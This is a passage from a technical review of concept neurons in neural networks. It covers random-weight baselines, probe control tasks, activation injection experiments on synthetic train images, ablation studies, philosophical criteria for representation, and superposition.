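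The results for objects agree with this. Baek and colleagues tested random networks on 1,000 classes of photographs and found selective neurons for only 39 of them. The classes with the most neurons tended to have simple layouts. Classes whose pictures clustered more tightly in the network's activations also tended to have more selective neurons (correlation 0.585). Untrained networks do poorly on finer distinctions. In *Challenging the Classical View*, a classifier that read facial expressions from an untrained network was right only about 16% of the time, close to chance, when tested on faces seen from a new angle.

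Several layers can produce selectivity that one layer cannot. The KAIST team traced number neurons to earlier neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily with the number of dots. Suppose that for n dots one neuron outputs max(0, n − 4) and another outputs max(0, 4 − n). A later neuron with a weight of −1 on each and a constant of 3 outputs

max(0, 3 − max(0, n − 4) − max(0, 4 − n))

This is 3 for four dots, 2 for three or five, and 0 for one or seven. If the weights are random, some of the many later neurons will have a roughly suitable combination of them by chance.

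### Language models with random weights

Researchers who search language models for concepts face a similar problem with random networks. They often use sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many parts called latents, each active for only a few inputs. A language model then describes what activates each latent, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the latent is active.

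Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. The trained and random models often had similar scores, though the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. When they instead gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance, so the method does not give high scores to pure noise.

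The latents themselves differed. In random models, a latent was typically active for one word or a few. In trained models, the later the layer, the more varied the words that activated a latent, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. A latent for the word "wagon" requires no learning, because each word enters the model with its own vector and random weights preserve much of that structure. If z lists which few features are present and a matrix D turns them into activations, then multiplying by random weights W gives

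W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few features remain, but in new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy networks that random layers can even strengthen this structure.

Latents are not neurons, so this does not show that random language models have concept neurons. But it affects what counts as evidence for them, because a good score for a concept that a single word gives away may reveal little about training. A concept that people express in many different words is a stronger test. Heap and colleagues cite contrasting work on chess, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be present in the input in the sparse form that random weights preserve.

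### Control tasks for probes and for neurons

A probe can also succeed because of what it learns during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with arbitrary labels. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one fixed label from the same 45 part-of-speech labels, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them word by word.

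They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the arbitrary labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The flexible probe's result is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, although its accuracy is slightly higher. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still builds its control task in the same two steps.

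A single neuron with one cut-off can't memorise anything, but the search for it has a similar freedom, because the experimenter picks the best of two million. Shuffling the labels of individual pictures measures how much luck this adds. To adapt the control task more closely, the arbitrary labels should carry over to new pictures, as they did for words:

1. Take trains with a single wagon, which can have one of six wall shapes and one of five roof shapes, or 30 designs.
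2. "Reinforced car" covers the five designs with doubled walls. Pick five designs at random as a control concept.
3. Choose the 20 neurons that best separate the control concept on one set of pictures, and score them on another.
4. Repeat with many random groups, and subtract the average control score from the score for the real concept.

However, this control is easy to beat, because a network could have a perfect neuron for every wall and roof and still do badly on random groups. For example, if all designs are equally common and the random group includes one design with doubled walls, a perfect neuron for doubled walls would detect 20% of the positive samples and respond to 16% of the negative ones, an accuracy of 52%.

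*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism of the original method, that arbitrary labels may produce a trivial task that does not resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control. For trains, a comparison with random groups would show that a neuron tracks a real visual feature, but testing whether relevance matters would still require a comparison with a real but irrelevant feature, such as superellipse walls.

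### Why the trains look different

Networks often retain simple features that their task does not need. The chance-level scores for open-roof cars do not contradict this, because an open roof is simple for people but not for a network. It changes only a few pixels in a picture whose background is a random photograph, which makes D/S very small. It can also be on any car of a train that may be tilted, so the network would have to combine evidence from many positions.

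Doubled walls are also small and can be on any wagon, yet the network has neurons that detect them with 99% accuracy. The most plausible explanation is that the network learned these detectors because the task needed them. Networks may rarely develop detectors for concepts this hard to extract unless the task requires them. Colour, or a face in the middle of a picture, is much easier to extract, and a network with random weights can already partly detect it.

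"War train" requires a further step, since it combines a passenger car and a reinforced car, which may be different wagons. A network trained for another task might keep some trace of circles or doubled walls but lose the combination, as with the hard clue in the lists of digits. Scoring single neurons in the Type B and Type C networks would test this.

A concept can therefore have a neuron without being relevant to the task, so the claim that irrelevant concepts have no neurons is too strong as a general rule. The evidence does support the claim that, among concepts about equally common and equally easy to detect, relevance makes a concept neuron more likely and sharper. The support for sharpness comes mainly from the networks trained on faces and on number. That irrelevant concepts can have neurons is certain for trivial concepts such as red and blue, but much less so for complex ones,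 because most of the irrelevant features that survived training were read by probes, and the face neurons in random networks may be only weakly selective.

An experimenter could test this directly in the Type A network without new labels. The brightness of the background photograph is easy to compute from the pixels and has nothing to do with the type of train. The experimenter could divide the pictures into bright and dark ones and score how well each neuron separates them, before and after training. If a neuron in the trained network separated them almost perfectly, that would show that even in this network a neuron can track a concept the task does not need. If the brightness score had fallen during training while the scores for reinforced cars had risen, that would support the other half of the revised claim.

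## Changing the neurons to see whether the network uses them

To test whether the Type A network uses its concept neurons, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite overwrote the neurons' activations while the network processed a picture. They changed 11 to 21 neurons at a time, and the network then gave the answer the ontology requires for 91% to 100% of the test pictures.

A high sensitivity score alone can't show that the network uses a neuron, because later layers may give its activation almost no weight.

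### How injection works

Once the experimenter has chosen a concept's neurons, injection takes three steps:

1. For each neuron, find the median of its activations over the positive samples and the median over the negative samples. These are its typical values for "present" and "absent".
2. Show the network a picture. When the calculation reaches one of the chosen neurons, replace its activation with the typical value for "present" or "absent".
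3. Let all the other neurons compute their activations as usual, and read the answer.

For example, a train with a circle in one wagon and ordinary walls throughout has a passenger car but no reinforced car, so it is not Type A, and the network's output should be close to 0. One of the 18 reinforced-car neurons might have typical values of 2.0 for "present" and 0.4 for "absent", and an activation of 0.5 for this picture. To inject "reinforced car", the experimenter changes the 0.5 to 2.0 and sets the other 17 neurons to their own values for "present". The passenger-car neurons still indicate a passenger car, so later neurons receive the combination that defines a war train. If the network uses these neurons according to the ontology, its output should rise to nearly 1.

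Injection tests what the network would output if it had detected doubled walls. Drawing doubled walls on the picture would not test this, because the network might fail to detect them.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also tried other replacement values. With neurons chosen by overlap score, the median produced the expected answer for 98.0% of pictures and the mode (the most common activation) for 97.3%. A third method, which adjusts the activations until a probe gives the desired reading, reached 89.7%. In 2023 it had reached only 65% to 87%, depending on the concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggested that the concept neurons carry much the same information, so the probe relied on a few of them and the method left most of the others unchanged.

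### Results on the trains

They sorted the test pictures into four sets by which value they injected and whether the ontology requires a different answer. The table gives an example of each for "reinforced car".

| Set (2025) | Injected value | Required answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | present | stays the same | Freight in every wagon, ordinary walls: still not Type A |
| S2 | present | changes | A circle in one wagon, ordinary walls: becomes Type A |
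| S3 | absent | stays the same | Nothing in any wagon: still Type A |
| S4 | absent | changes | A circle in one wagon, doubled walls on another: no longer Type A |

The 2023 version uses the same four labels for different sets. The 2025 results below are the percentages of pictures for which the network gave the expected answer.

| Injected concept | Neurons | S1: present, same answer | S2: present, new answer | S3: absent, same answer | S4: absent, new answer |
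|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Passenger car | 21 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| Reinforced car | 18 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 92.0 |
| War train | 11 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

If an injection did nothing, the network would score about 99%, its ordinary accuracy, where the answer should stay the same, and about 1% where it should change. The scores of 91% or more in S2 and S4 therefore show that these neurons strongly affect the answer. The high scores in S1 and S3 show that the effect is fairly specific.

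De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tuned the number of neurons by how well injection worked, so the table describes the group of top-scoring neurons that worked best. It doesn't show that every high-scoring neuron matters.

### Neurons for the concept or for the answer

A Type A train is defined as a war train or an empty train. Injecting either concept should therefore always produce the answer "Type A", so neurons that only encoded the network's answer would pass S1 and S2 for both concepts.

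One of the 2023 test sets can rule out this explanation because it contains only Type A trains that should stay Type A when a concept becomes absent. For "war train", these are empty trains. If the war-train neurons simply carried the answer, setting them to "absent" would make the network reject these trains, but 98.7% stayed Type A. In the same test for "empty train", 99.5% stayed Type A. Neurons near the output may still contribute, but the changed neurons evidently distinguish the two ways a train can be Type A.

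That success depended on how de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose the neurons. In 2023, injecting "war train" worked for 99.0% of pictures when they used the overlap score, 66.6% with rank correlation and 65.7% with accuracy. These are averages over three sets, since no train stays outside Type A after becoming a war train. If the chosen neurons carried only the answer, the injection would work on two of the three sets and fail on empty trains, averaging about 67%. Other patterns of failure could produce the same average, but the match suggests that rank correlation and accuracy led them to neurons for "Type A" instead of "war train".

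"Reinforced car" and "passenger car" are better evidence, because injecting either one should change some answers and not others. Neurons that pushed every picture towards "Type A" would also change the answers that should stay the same. In 2023, injecting "reinforced car" into trains that were not Type A changed the answer for 99.2% of the trains where it should, and left it alone for 98.5% of the trains where it shouldn't. The figures for "passenger car" were 99.9% and 98.6%.

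The worst result in 2023 was for making "passenger car" absent in Type A trains that should stay Type A. These trains are empty, so they already have no passenger car, yet the network rejected about a quarter of them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suspected that the network had learned a misleading association. Another possible explanation is the replacement value. Most trains without a passenger car carry freight, so the typical value for "absent" is the value for a freight train. If some of these neurons activate differently for empty trains, the injection replaces "empty" with "freight", and rejecting the train is then reasonable.

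### Effects on related concepts

Injecting a concept should also change how the network represents related concepts. For empty trains and passenger cars, this worked in only one direction. Injecting "empty train" switched the passenger-car probe to "absent" for 95.6% of pictures, but injecting "passenger car" switched the empty-train probe to "absent" for only 2%.

The 95.6% figure may overstate how far the injected information spread, because a probe reads many of the network's activations, possibly including the neurons that the experimenter overwrote. The passenger-car probe's output could then change even if the rest of the network did not respond. Hiding the overwritten neurons from the probe would rule this out.

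The 2% is easier to interpret. The network probably recognises an empty train by the lack of shapes in its wagons, and a signal for "passenger car" does not cancel that evidence. This helps explain the weaker results for passenger cars in the 2025 table. When an empty train with ordinary walls gains a passenger car, it should no longer be Type A, but the network still detects an empty train. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite reached a similar conclusion after inspecting the pictures that failed.

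### Road signs and a dog's face

They also tried injection on photographs. The table shows the percentage of expected answers for the road-sign network, which was 99% accurate on ordinary pictures.

| Test set | Black band (43 neurons) | Black symbol (148 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| S1: present, same answer | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| S2: present, new answer | 98.3 | 91.4 |
| S3: absent, same answer | 99.9 | 99.3 |
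| S4: absent, new answer | 94.7 | 96.0 |

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite think "black symbol" needed more neurons because signs carry many different symbols. The method clearly works on real photographs, but these concepts are closely related to the network's answers. The four types of sign seem to be the four combinations of having or lacking a symbol and a band, so neurons that track the answers could account for much of its success.

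The Rhodesian ridgeback experiment used MobileNetV2, an existing network with about 7 million neurons, and 98 pictures to define the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face". The dogs' faces in the test photographs were then covered, and the concept was injected into 109 neurons.

| Test photographs | Breed is the network's first choice | Breed is among its first five |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | 100% |
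| Face covered | 36% | 64% |
| Face covered, concept injected | 64% | 88% |

Injection thus recovered 28 of the 34 percentage points lost when the face was covered. In another test, injecting the face corrected 48% of 329 ridgeback pictures that the network had misclassified.

All the pictures in these tests showed ridgebacks, so neurons that pushed the network towards the answer "Rhodesian ridgeback" could have produced the same results. Injecting the face into pictures of other breeds would help to test this. The network should still recognise most Labradors if it uses the face as one clue among several, but should label them as ridgebacks if the neurons push it towards that answer.

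### Two missing controls

Neither version of the paper reports an injection into randomly chosen neurons. This control would show how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the network. The random neurons should come from the same dense layers as the concept neurons, because a random choice from all two million would mostly pick neurons that respond to small patches of the picture. The injection should also change the random neurons' activations by about as much as it changes those of the concept neurons.

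A general disturbance is unlikely to explain the results, because overwriting the neurons changed nearly all the answers that should change and almost none of the others. Performance also dropped sharply when the selection included too many low-scoring neurons, so the choice of neurons matters. Overwriting randomly chosen neurons would give a baseline for how much it matters.

The papers don't report injections of non-relevant concepts either, such as "open-roof car", which should leave every answer unchanged. If such an injection often changed the answer, it would be altering something other than the named concept. However, an unchanged answer would be only weak evidence that the injection alters nothing else, because the best open-roof neurons barely separate the samples. Their typical values for "present" and "absent" must be similar, so the injection would hardly change their activations.

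Injecting "mixed train" would be more informative. The neurons that best track it probably track passenger cars, so injecting it into a loaded train with a reinforced car but no passenger car would probably change the answer to Type A. Someone who saw only this result might mistakenly conclude that the network uses the concept "mixed train". The reliability of an injected concept's name therefore depends on the samples that define the concept.

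### States that no picture produces

Injection may also put the network into a state that no picture would cause, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Each replacement value is ordinary, because it is the neuron's own median, but the combination may not be. Neurons that track the concept but narrowly missed the threshold keep their original activations, so after an injection of "reinforced car", some neurons indicate a reinforced car while others indicate none.

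A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, a₁ = a₂, and a later neuron outputs

max(0, a₁ − a₂ − 1)

This output is 0 for every real picture. If an experimenter sets a₁ to 2 and leaves a₂ at 0, the output becomes 1. If that output pushes the network towards "Type A", the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts, but through a route that the network never uses for real pictures.

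*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside a network's natural range. It distinguishes harmless cases, where leaving that range doesn't affect how the network works, from pernicious ones like the example above. Researchers disagree about how often the pernicious kind occurs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gave an existing language model extra pathways that have no effect on its ordinary test prompts. This created cases where the right verdict is known, which researchers can use to score methods for detecting misleading interventions.

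Median values are cautious compared with those used in some other experiments. *Psychological Concept Neurons* simultaneously sets every unit for a target concept to its 99th percentile, a level the unit exceeds for only 1% of the dataset. Some other experiments multiply activations by up to 15.

Researchers can check whether an altered state is plausible. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the overall size of a layer's activations before and after each intervention. The ratio stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, within the range of 0.90 to 1.11 that mostly covered natural variation between trials. But injection changes only about 20 neurons, and a check on a whole layer can miss an impossible combination of activations in so few.

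The trains allow a stricter check because the program that draws them could produce the same train on the same background twice, once with ordinary walls and once with one car's walls doubled. An experimenter could inject "reinforced car" into the network's activations for the first picture, then compare the later layers, neuron by neuron, with those for the second. If they matched, the injection would have reproduced the state that a picture of a reinforced car normally produces.

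### Ablations in which selective neurons did not matter

Some well-known studies suggest that selective neurons are no more important than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes (a dataset called CIFAR-10) and ImageNet photographs. They measured how selective each unit is for one class:

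selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. They then ablated each unit by setting its activation to zero and recorded how much the network's loss increased.

In the digit network, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Ablating selective units in the ImageNet network did no more damage than ablating other units.

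Morcos and colleagues also found that networks relied more on individual units when they had memorised randomly shuffled labels than when they had learned real patterns. Among 200 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. This suggests that a network as accurate as the Type A network should not depend heavily on any one neuron.

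These results are compatible with successful injection because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the network's output classes, and they said that their findings might not extend to features. In the trains task, a passenger car is a feature, while the classes are "Type A" and "not Type A". The measure Morcos and colleagues used also relies only on averages, and Gale and colleagues showed that it can give high scores to units that are inactive for much of their own class.

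More importantly, they correlated selectivity with the effect of removing one unit at a time. Suppose 18 neurons contribute equally to a sum, and the network detects a reinforced car when the sum exceeds half its usual value. Removing one neuron lowers the sum by about 6%, which doesn't change the result, but overwriting all 18 does.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, agreed that removing single units can mislead when several carry the same information. They also pointed out that ablation tests only what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to work with, and can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. So they changed the training itself:

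loss = usual loss − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity during training, and a positive α rewards it. For each value of α, 20 copies of each network were trained. In ResNet18, a network that classified photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty that lowered selectivity to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as with no penalty, but accuracy fell once selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity always reduced accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting.

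The penalty could have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had reduced their selectivity too. Networks can therefore classify images well with much less class selectivity than ordinary training produces.

That doesn't show whether a network uses the selective neurons that ordinary training produces. A closer test of the hypothesis about concept neurons would be to retrain the Type A network with a penalty on selectivity for passenger cars. If accuracy stayed at 99% and no neuron tracked passenger cars, the task would not require such neurons, even though the original network uses them.

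### Later replies

Removing a unit can reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, if accuracy falls by 10 percentage points on one class and stays the same on the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore examined each class separately. In one example, removing a unit lowered accuracy by more than 10% for some scenes where beds matter, such as bedrooms and youth hostels. Leavitt and Morcos add that the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for, and that gains in other classes could offset the loss.

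Removing units in groups can also change the result, though the evidence is mixed. According to Leavitt and Morcos, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed the result for single units, but its ablations of growing groups suggested that selectivity is beneficial. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) ablated growing groups of units in a fully trained ResNet-50 and found that removing the most class-selective units did less damage than removing random ones.

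In language models, researchers have more often tested neurons chosen for something narrower than an output class. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish two senses of a word such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating the same number of random neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons for one sense made the model worse at predicting sentences that used that sense, but hardly affected its predictions for sentences that used the other. This comparison between senses is close to the control missing from the trains experiment. The result supports the view that models use such neurons, although the effects were small in absolute terms.

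The number of units removed also matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units in language models that responded most to grammar. Removing the top 0.5% had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar test, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing 5% had an effect of 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units, so much of the damage at that size would have happened whichever units were removed.

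*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much sharper separation between kinds of task in six models. Ablating neurons selected for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. But the researchers chose these neurons by estimating how much each contributed to the model's answers. The result shows that different kinds of task depend on different neurons, but not whether they depend on the neurons that track a concept.

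A neuron can also track something the model uses without being important to the model's predictions. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one unit distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Removing its output had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Removing the whole direction in activation space that separates the two kinds of word did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The paper attributes the unit's small effect to redundancy, since many units carry the same feature.

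### What representing a concept requires

Suppose a group of neurons tracks reinforced cars and the network uses them. Philosophers have asked whether this is enough to say that the neurons represent reinforced cars. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations:

- **Information:** it carries information about the property.
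- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Harding tests for information with probes. The test for use is an intervention that makes the information about one property less certain and leaves information about other properties alone. If a is the intervention, h the original activations and g_Y a probe for some other property Y, then

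D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

where D measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities move. Without this condition, an experimenter might credit "reinforced car" with an effect that really came from disturbing "passenger car". Harding suggests comparing the movement with that caused by random interventions of the same size.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did not check whether injecting one concept changes unrelated ones. Probes could show whether injecting "reinforced car" leaves the readings for "passenger car" and "freight wagon" unchanged. Logically related concepts are harder to test because some of them should change. For example, injecting "empty train" should remove "passenger car". Harding's framework allows for this because an explanation can predict changes in later layers. The experimenter would check that other concepts stay the same in the layer where the injection happens, and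 that related ones change in later layers as the ontology requires.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding would correct the property in the activations and check whether the output improves. The trains experiment comes close to this. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took Type A trains that the network had rejected and used probes to find those in which it had failed to detect a reinforced car. Injecting "reinforced car" corrected the answer for 96.1% of these trains, and the figure for undetected passenger cars was 98.7%. The neurons seem to have misrepresented these pictures in a way that explains the network's mistakes.

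*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the criteria of information and use but argues that the third, misrepresentation, need not be a condition for having a representation. It also objects to tying representation to one task, because the resulting claims are less general. That objection makes little difference for the Type A network, which has only one task.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) raises a different problem, which is that many meanings fit the same positive and negative samples. The samples cover only part of a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, whereas its meaning includes its relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal. A network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Likewise, the reinforced-car neurons may track pairs of parallel lines, and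 injection would work equally well as long as only reinforced cars have them.

Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses and testing them on artificial datasets with labels for intermediate concepts. XTRAINS is such a dataset, and the checks on related concepts test meaning in this sense. "An empty train has no passenger car" and "a train with a passenger car is not empty" are logically equivalent, so anyone who understands both concepts accepts both statements. The network's readings usually followed the first statement but almost never the second. Its neurons for "empty train" and "passenger car" respond to nearly the right trains and affect its answers, but the network has learned only part of the relation between the two concepts.

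## How many neurons carry one concept

To inject a concept into the Type A network, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite overwrote 11 to 21 neurons. This shows that a small group can change the answer, but not how few neurons are enough to carry a concept. Probes give a rough estimate of that number. In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for small sets of activations from which a probe could read relevant concepts, across 12 network-concept pairs. For six pairs, 2 to 14 activations were enough. For the other six, the search kept between 453 and 2,374.

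### How few activations a probe needs

The search works backwards from the network's output:

1. Train a probe on all the activations in the last layer.
2. Rank the activations by how much the probe depends on them, drop the lowest 20%, and train a new probe on the rest.
3. Repeat until about eight reductions in a row bring no improvement. Then combine the best set so far with the activations of the layer before, and start again.
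4. Stop when a whole layer brings no improvement.

| Concept | Network | Activations kept | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | Type A | 2 | 99.4% |
| Reinforced car | Type A | 4 | 99.3% |
| War train | Type A | 4 | 99.3% |
| Rural train | Type C | 7 | 99.2% |
| Long wagon | Type C | 12 | 98.1% |
| Mixed train | Type C | 14 | 97.5% |
| Freight wagon | Type A | 453 | 92.6% |
| Freight wagon | Type C | 519 | 95.0% |
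| Long train | Type B | 534 | 97.0% |
| Passenger train | Type B | 1,107 | 94.3% |
| Freight train | Type B | 1,247 | 94.9% |
| Freight wagon | Type B | 2,374 | 96.3% |

Three of the four Type A concepts needed only a few activations, while all four Type B concepts needed hundreds or thousands.

The large counts are upper bounds, because the search ranks sets by accuracy and uses size only to break ties. It compared probes on 200 pictures, so a set of 1,000 activations that sorted 191 of them correctly would beat a set of ten that sorted 190. Ties are also more common near perfect accuracy. A probe that is right 99.4% of the time sorts all 200 pictures correctly in about 31% of tries, and after that only a smaller perfect set can replace it. At 95% accuracy, the search tends to keep whichever set scored highest by chance. Part of the gap between 14 and 453 may therefore come from the search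 method.

Averaging could widen the gap further. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite averaged each experiment over 20 repetitions. If they also averaged the counts, the 453 for freight wagons could come from 19 sets of ten activations and one set of 8,870.

Still, some of these concepts may really be spread over more neurons. A freight wagon can hold squares, triangles, diamonds or hexagons, so the network might have a good neuron for each shape but none for freight in general. Whether a train counts as a long, freight or passenger train depends on how many wagons of some kind it has, and the network might count those wagons using many neurons.

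The single-neuron scores that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite later published therefore come from the kind of network where the number of neurons per concept was mostly low. The scores also omit freight wagons, the one concept with a high count in that kind of network.

A probe can also need fewer activations than the number of neurons that carry the concept, because neurons that repeat information it already has add little. For reinforced cars, a probe needed four activations, but 21 neurons had an overlap score above 0.90 in the 2023 test.

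### Why a network might use single neurons

Part of a network's arithmetic gives training no reason to prefer one neuron per concept. If we rotate a layer's activations h with a matrix R, as Bau and colleagues did with a scene classifier, the next layer's weights W can compensate:

(W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h

Without a nonlinear function, rotating a layer's activations and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves the loss unchanged. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, so rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. Researchers call this a privileged basis, meaning that the directions of the individual neurons are special.

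*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's language model. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that could make verbs agree with their subjects. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used neurons' activations, taken just after the nonlinear function, than when they used the same layers' outputs after one more multiplication by weights. That multiplication mixes the neurons' activations, and no nonlinear function then acts on each result separately.

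A privileged basis makes concept neurons possible, but the network may still have more concepts to store than neurons to store them in.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds the directions of the concepts that are present, then adds 1 to each neuron's activation so that none is negative. To read a concept, a later neuron subtracts 1 from each of the two activations, takes the dot product of the result with the concept's direction, and applies ReLU.

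| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If at most one concept is present, the readings are perfect. If two are present, each reading is halved, and if all three are present, the activations are the same as when none are. Superposition therefore causes little error when concepts rarely occur together.

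Neuron 2 is polysemantic, because B raises its activation and C lowers it, but it can still look like a good concept neuron for B. If B and C occur independently and C appears in a fraction c of pictures, where c is at most one half, the best cut-off on neuron 2 detects B with an accuracy of 1 − c/2 on a balanced set. If C appears in 1% of pictures, the accuracy is 99.5%. A high score for one concept therefore doesn't rule out superposition, so an experimenter has to score the same neuron for other concepts too.

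Superposition is a weaker objection for trains than for language. About 32% of trains have a passenger car, so a neuron that also activated for passenger cars in this way would be only 84% accurate for its other concept. The network must also recognise passenger cars and reinforced cars when they occur together, which is when superposition works worst. The dense part of the network also has thousands of activations for a handful of relevant concepts. A language model must represent far more concepts, most of which are absent from any given sentence.

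### An argument from many inputs

In *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2021) argue that selective neurons are likely whenever neurons have many inputs. Two random vectors of n numbers are nearly perpendicular when n is large. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. If a neuron's weights line up with one stimulus, its weighted sum for almost any other stimulus is close to zero and below its threshold.

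In their model, the weights line up through Hebbian learning, a rule that moves a neuron's weights towards the inputs that make it fire. After learning, a neuron responds to exactly one of L stimuli with probability

S = P^(L − 1)

where P is the probability that it stays silent for one particular other stimulus. P rises steeply with the number of inputs. For 400 stimuli, their formula makes almost no neurons selective with ten inputs, but roughly 90% with 20 inputs and over 99% with 30.

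A concept cell must respond to more than one stimulus, so a second layer of neurons links stimuli that arrive close together in time. In a simulation with 48 sound waves, neurons in this layer learned to respond to one of 12 musical notes regardless of the wave's phase. Calvo Tapia and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the layer needs about 10,000 inputs. The required number of inputs grows with the cube of the number of stimuli in a concept, if other settings stay the same.

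This argument is stronger for memory in brains than for trained classifiers. The model learns without labels or a loss, and its derivation assumes random stimuli, whereas pictures of trains resemble each other. Thousands of those pictures contain a passenger car, and the number of inputs needed grows with the cube of the number of stimuli a concept covers, so ten times as many stimuli would need 1,000 times as many inputs. The argument also doesn't explain why relevant concepts would have neurons and irrelevant ones would not.

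### An argument from energy

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason that applies more directly to networks trained on a loss. It assumes that activations can't be negative and that large activations are penalized. Mixing two factors in one neuron then wastes energy, measured as the average squared activation.

For example, suppose two independent factors each vary evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries one factor needs a constant of 1 to keep its activation from going below zero. A neuron that carries 0.8 times one factor minus 0.6 times the other can reach −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4. So does a second neuron that carries 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times the other. Each neuron's energy is the variance of its activation, which is 1/3 in every case, plus the square of its constant:

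- Separate neurons: 2 × (1/3 + 1²) = 2.67
- Mixed neurons: 2 × (1/3 + 1.4²) = 4.59

Both pairs of neurons carry the same information, but the mixed pair uses 72% more energy. Whittington and colleagues proved that when the factors are independent and the total variance is fixed, the linear code that uses the least energy has at most one factor per neuron. They later corrected a second theorem, about networks that must reconstruct their data, by limiting it to linear codes. In such networks, a mixed nonlinear code can use half the energy of the best linear one.

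In experiments that went beyond the proof, small networks developed neurons for single factors when training kept activations from being negative and penalised both large activations and large weights. In linear networks, removing any one of these constraints produced neurons that mixed factors. When the inputs were nonlinear mixtures of the factors, only the later layers separated the factors. Similarly, most concept neurons in the Type A network are in the dense layers.

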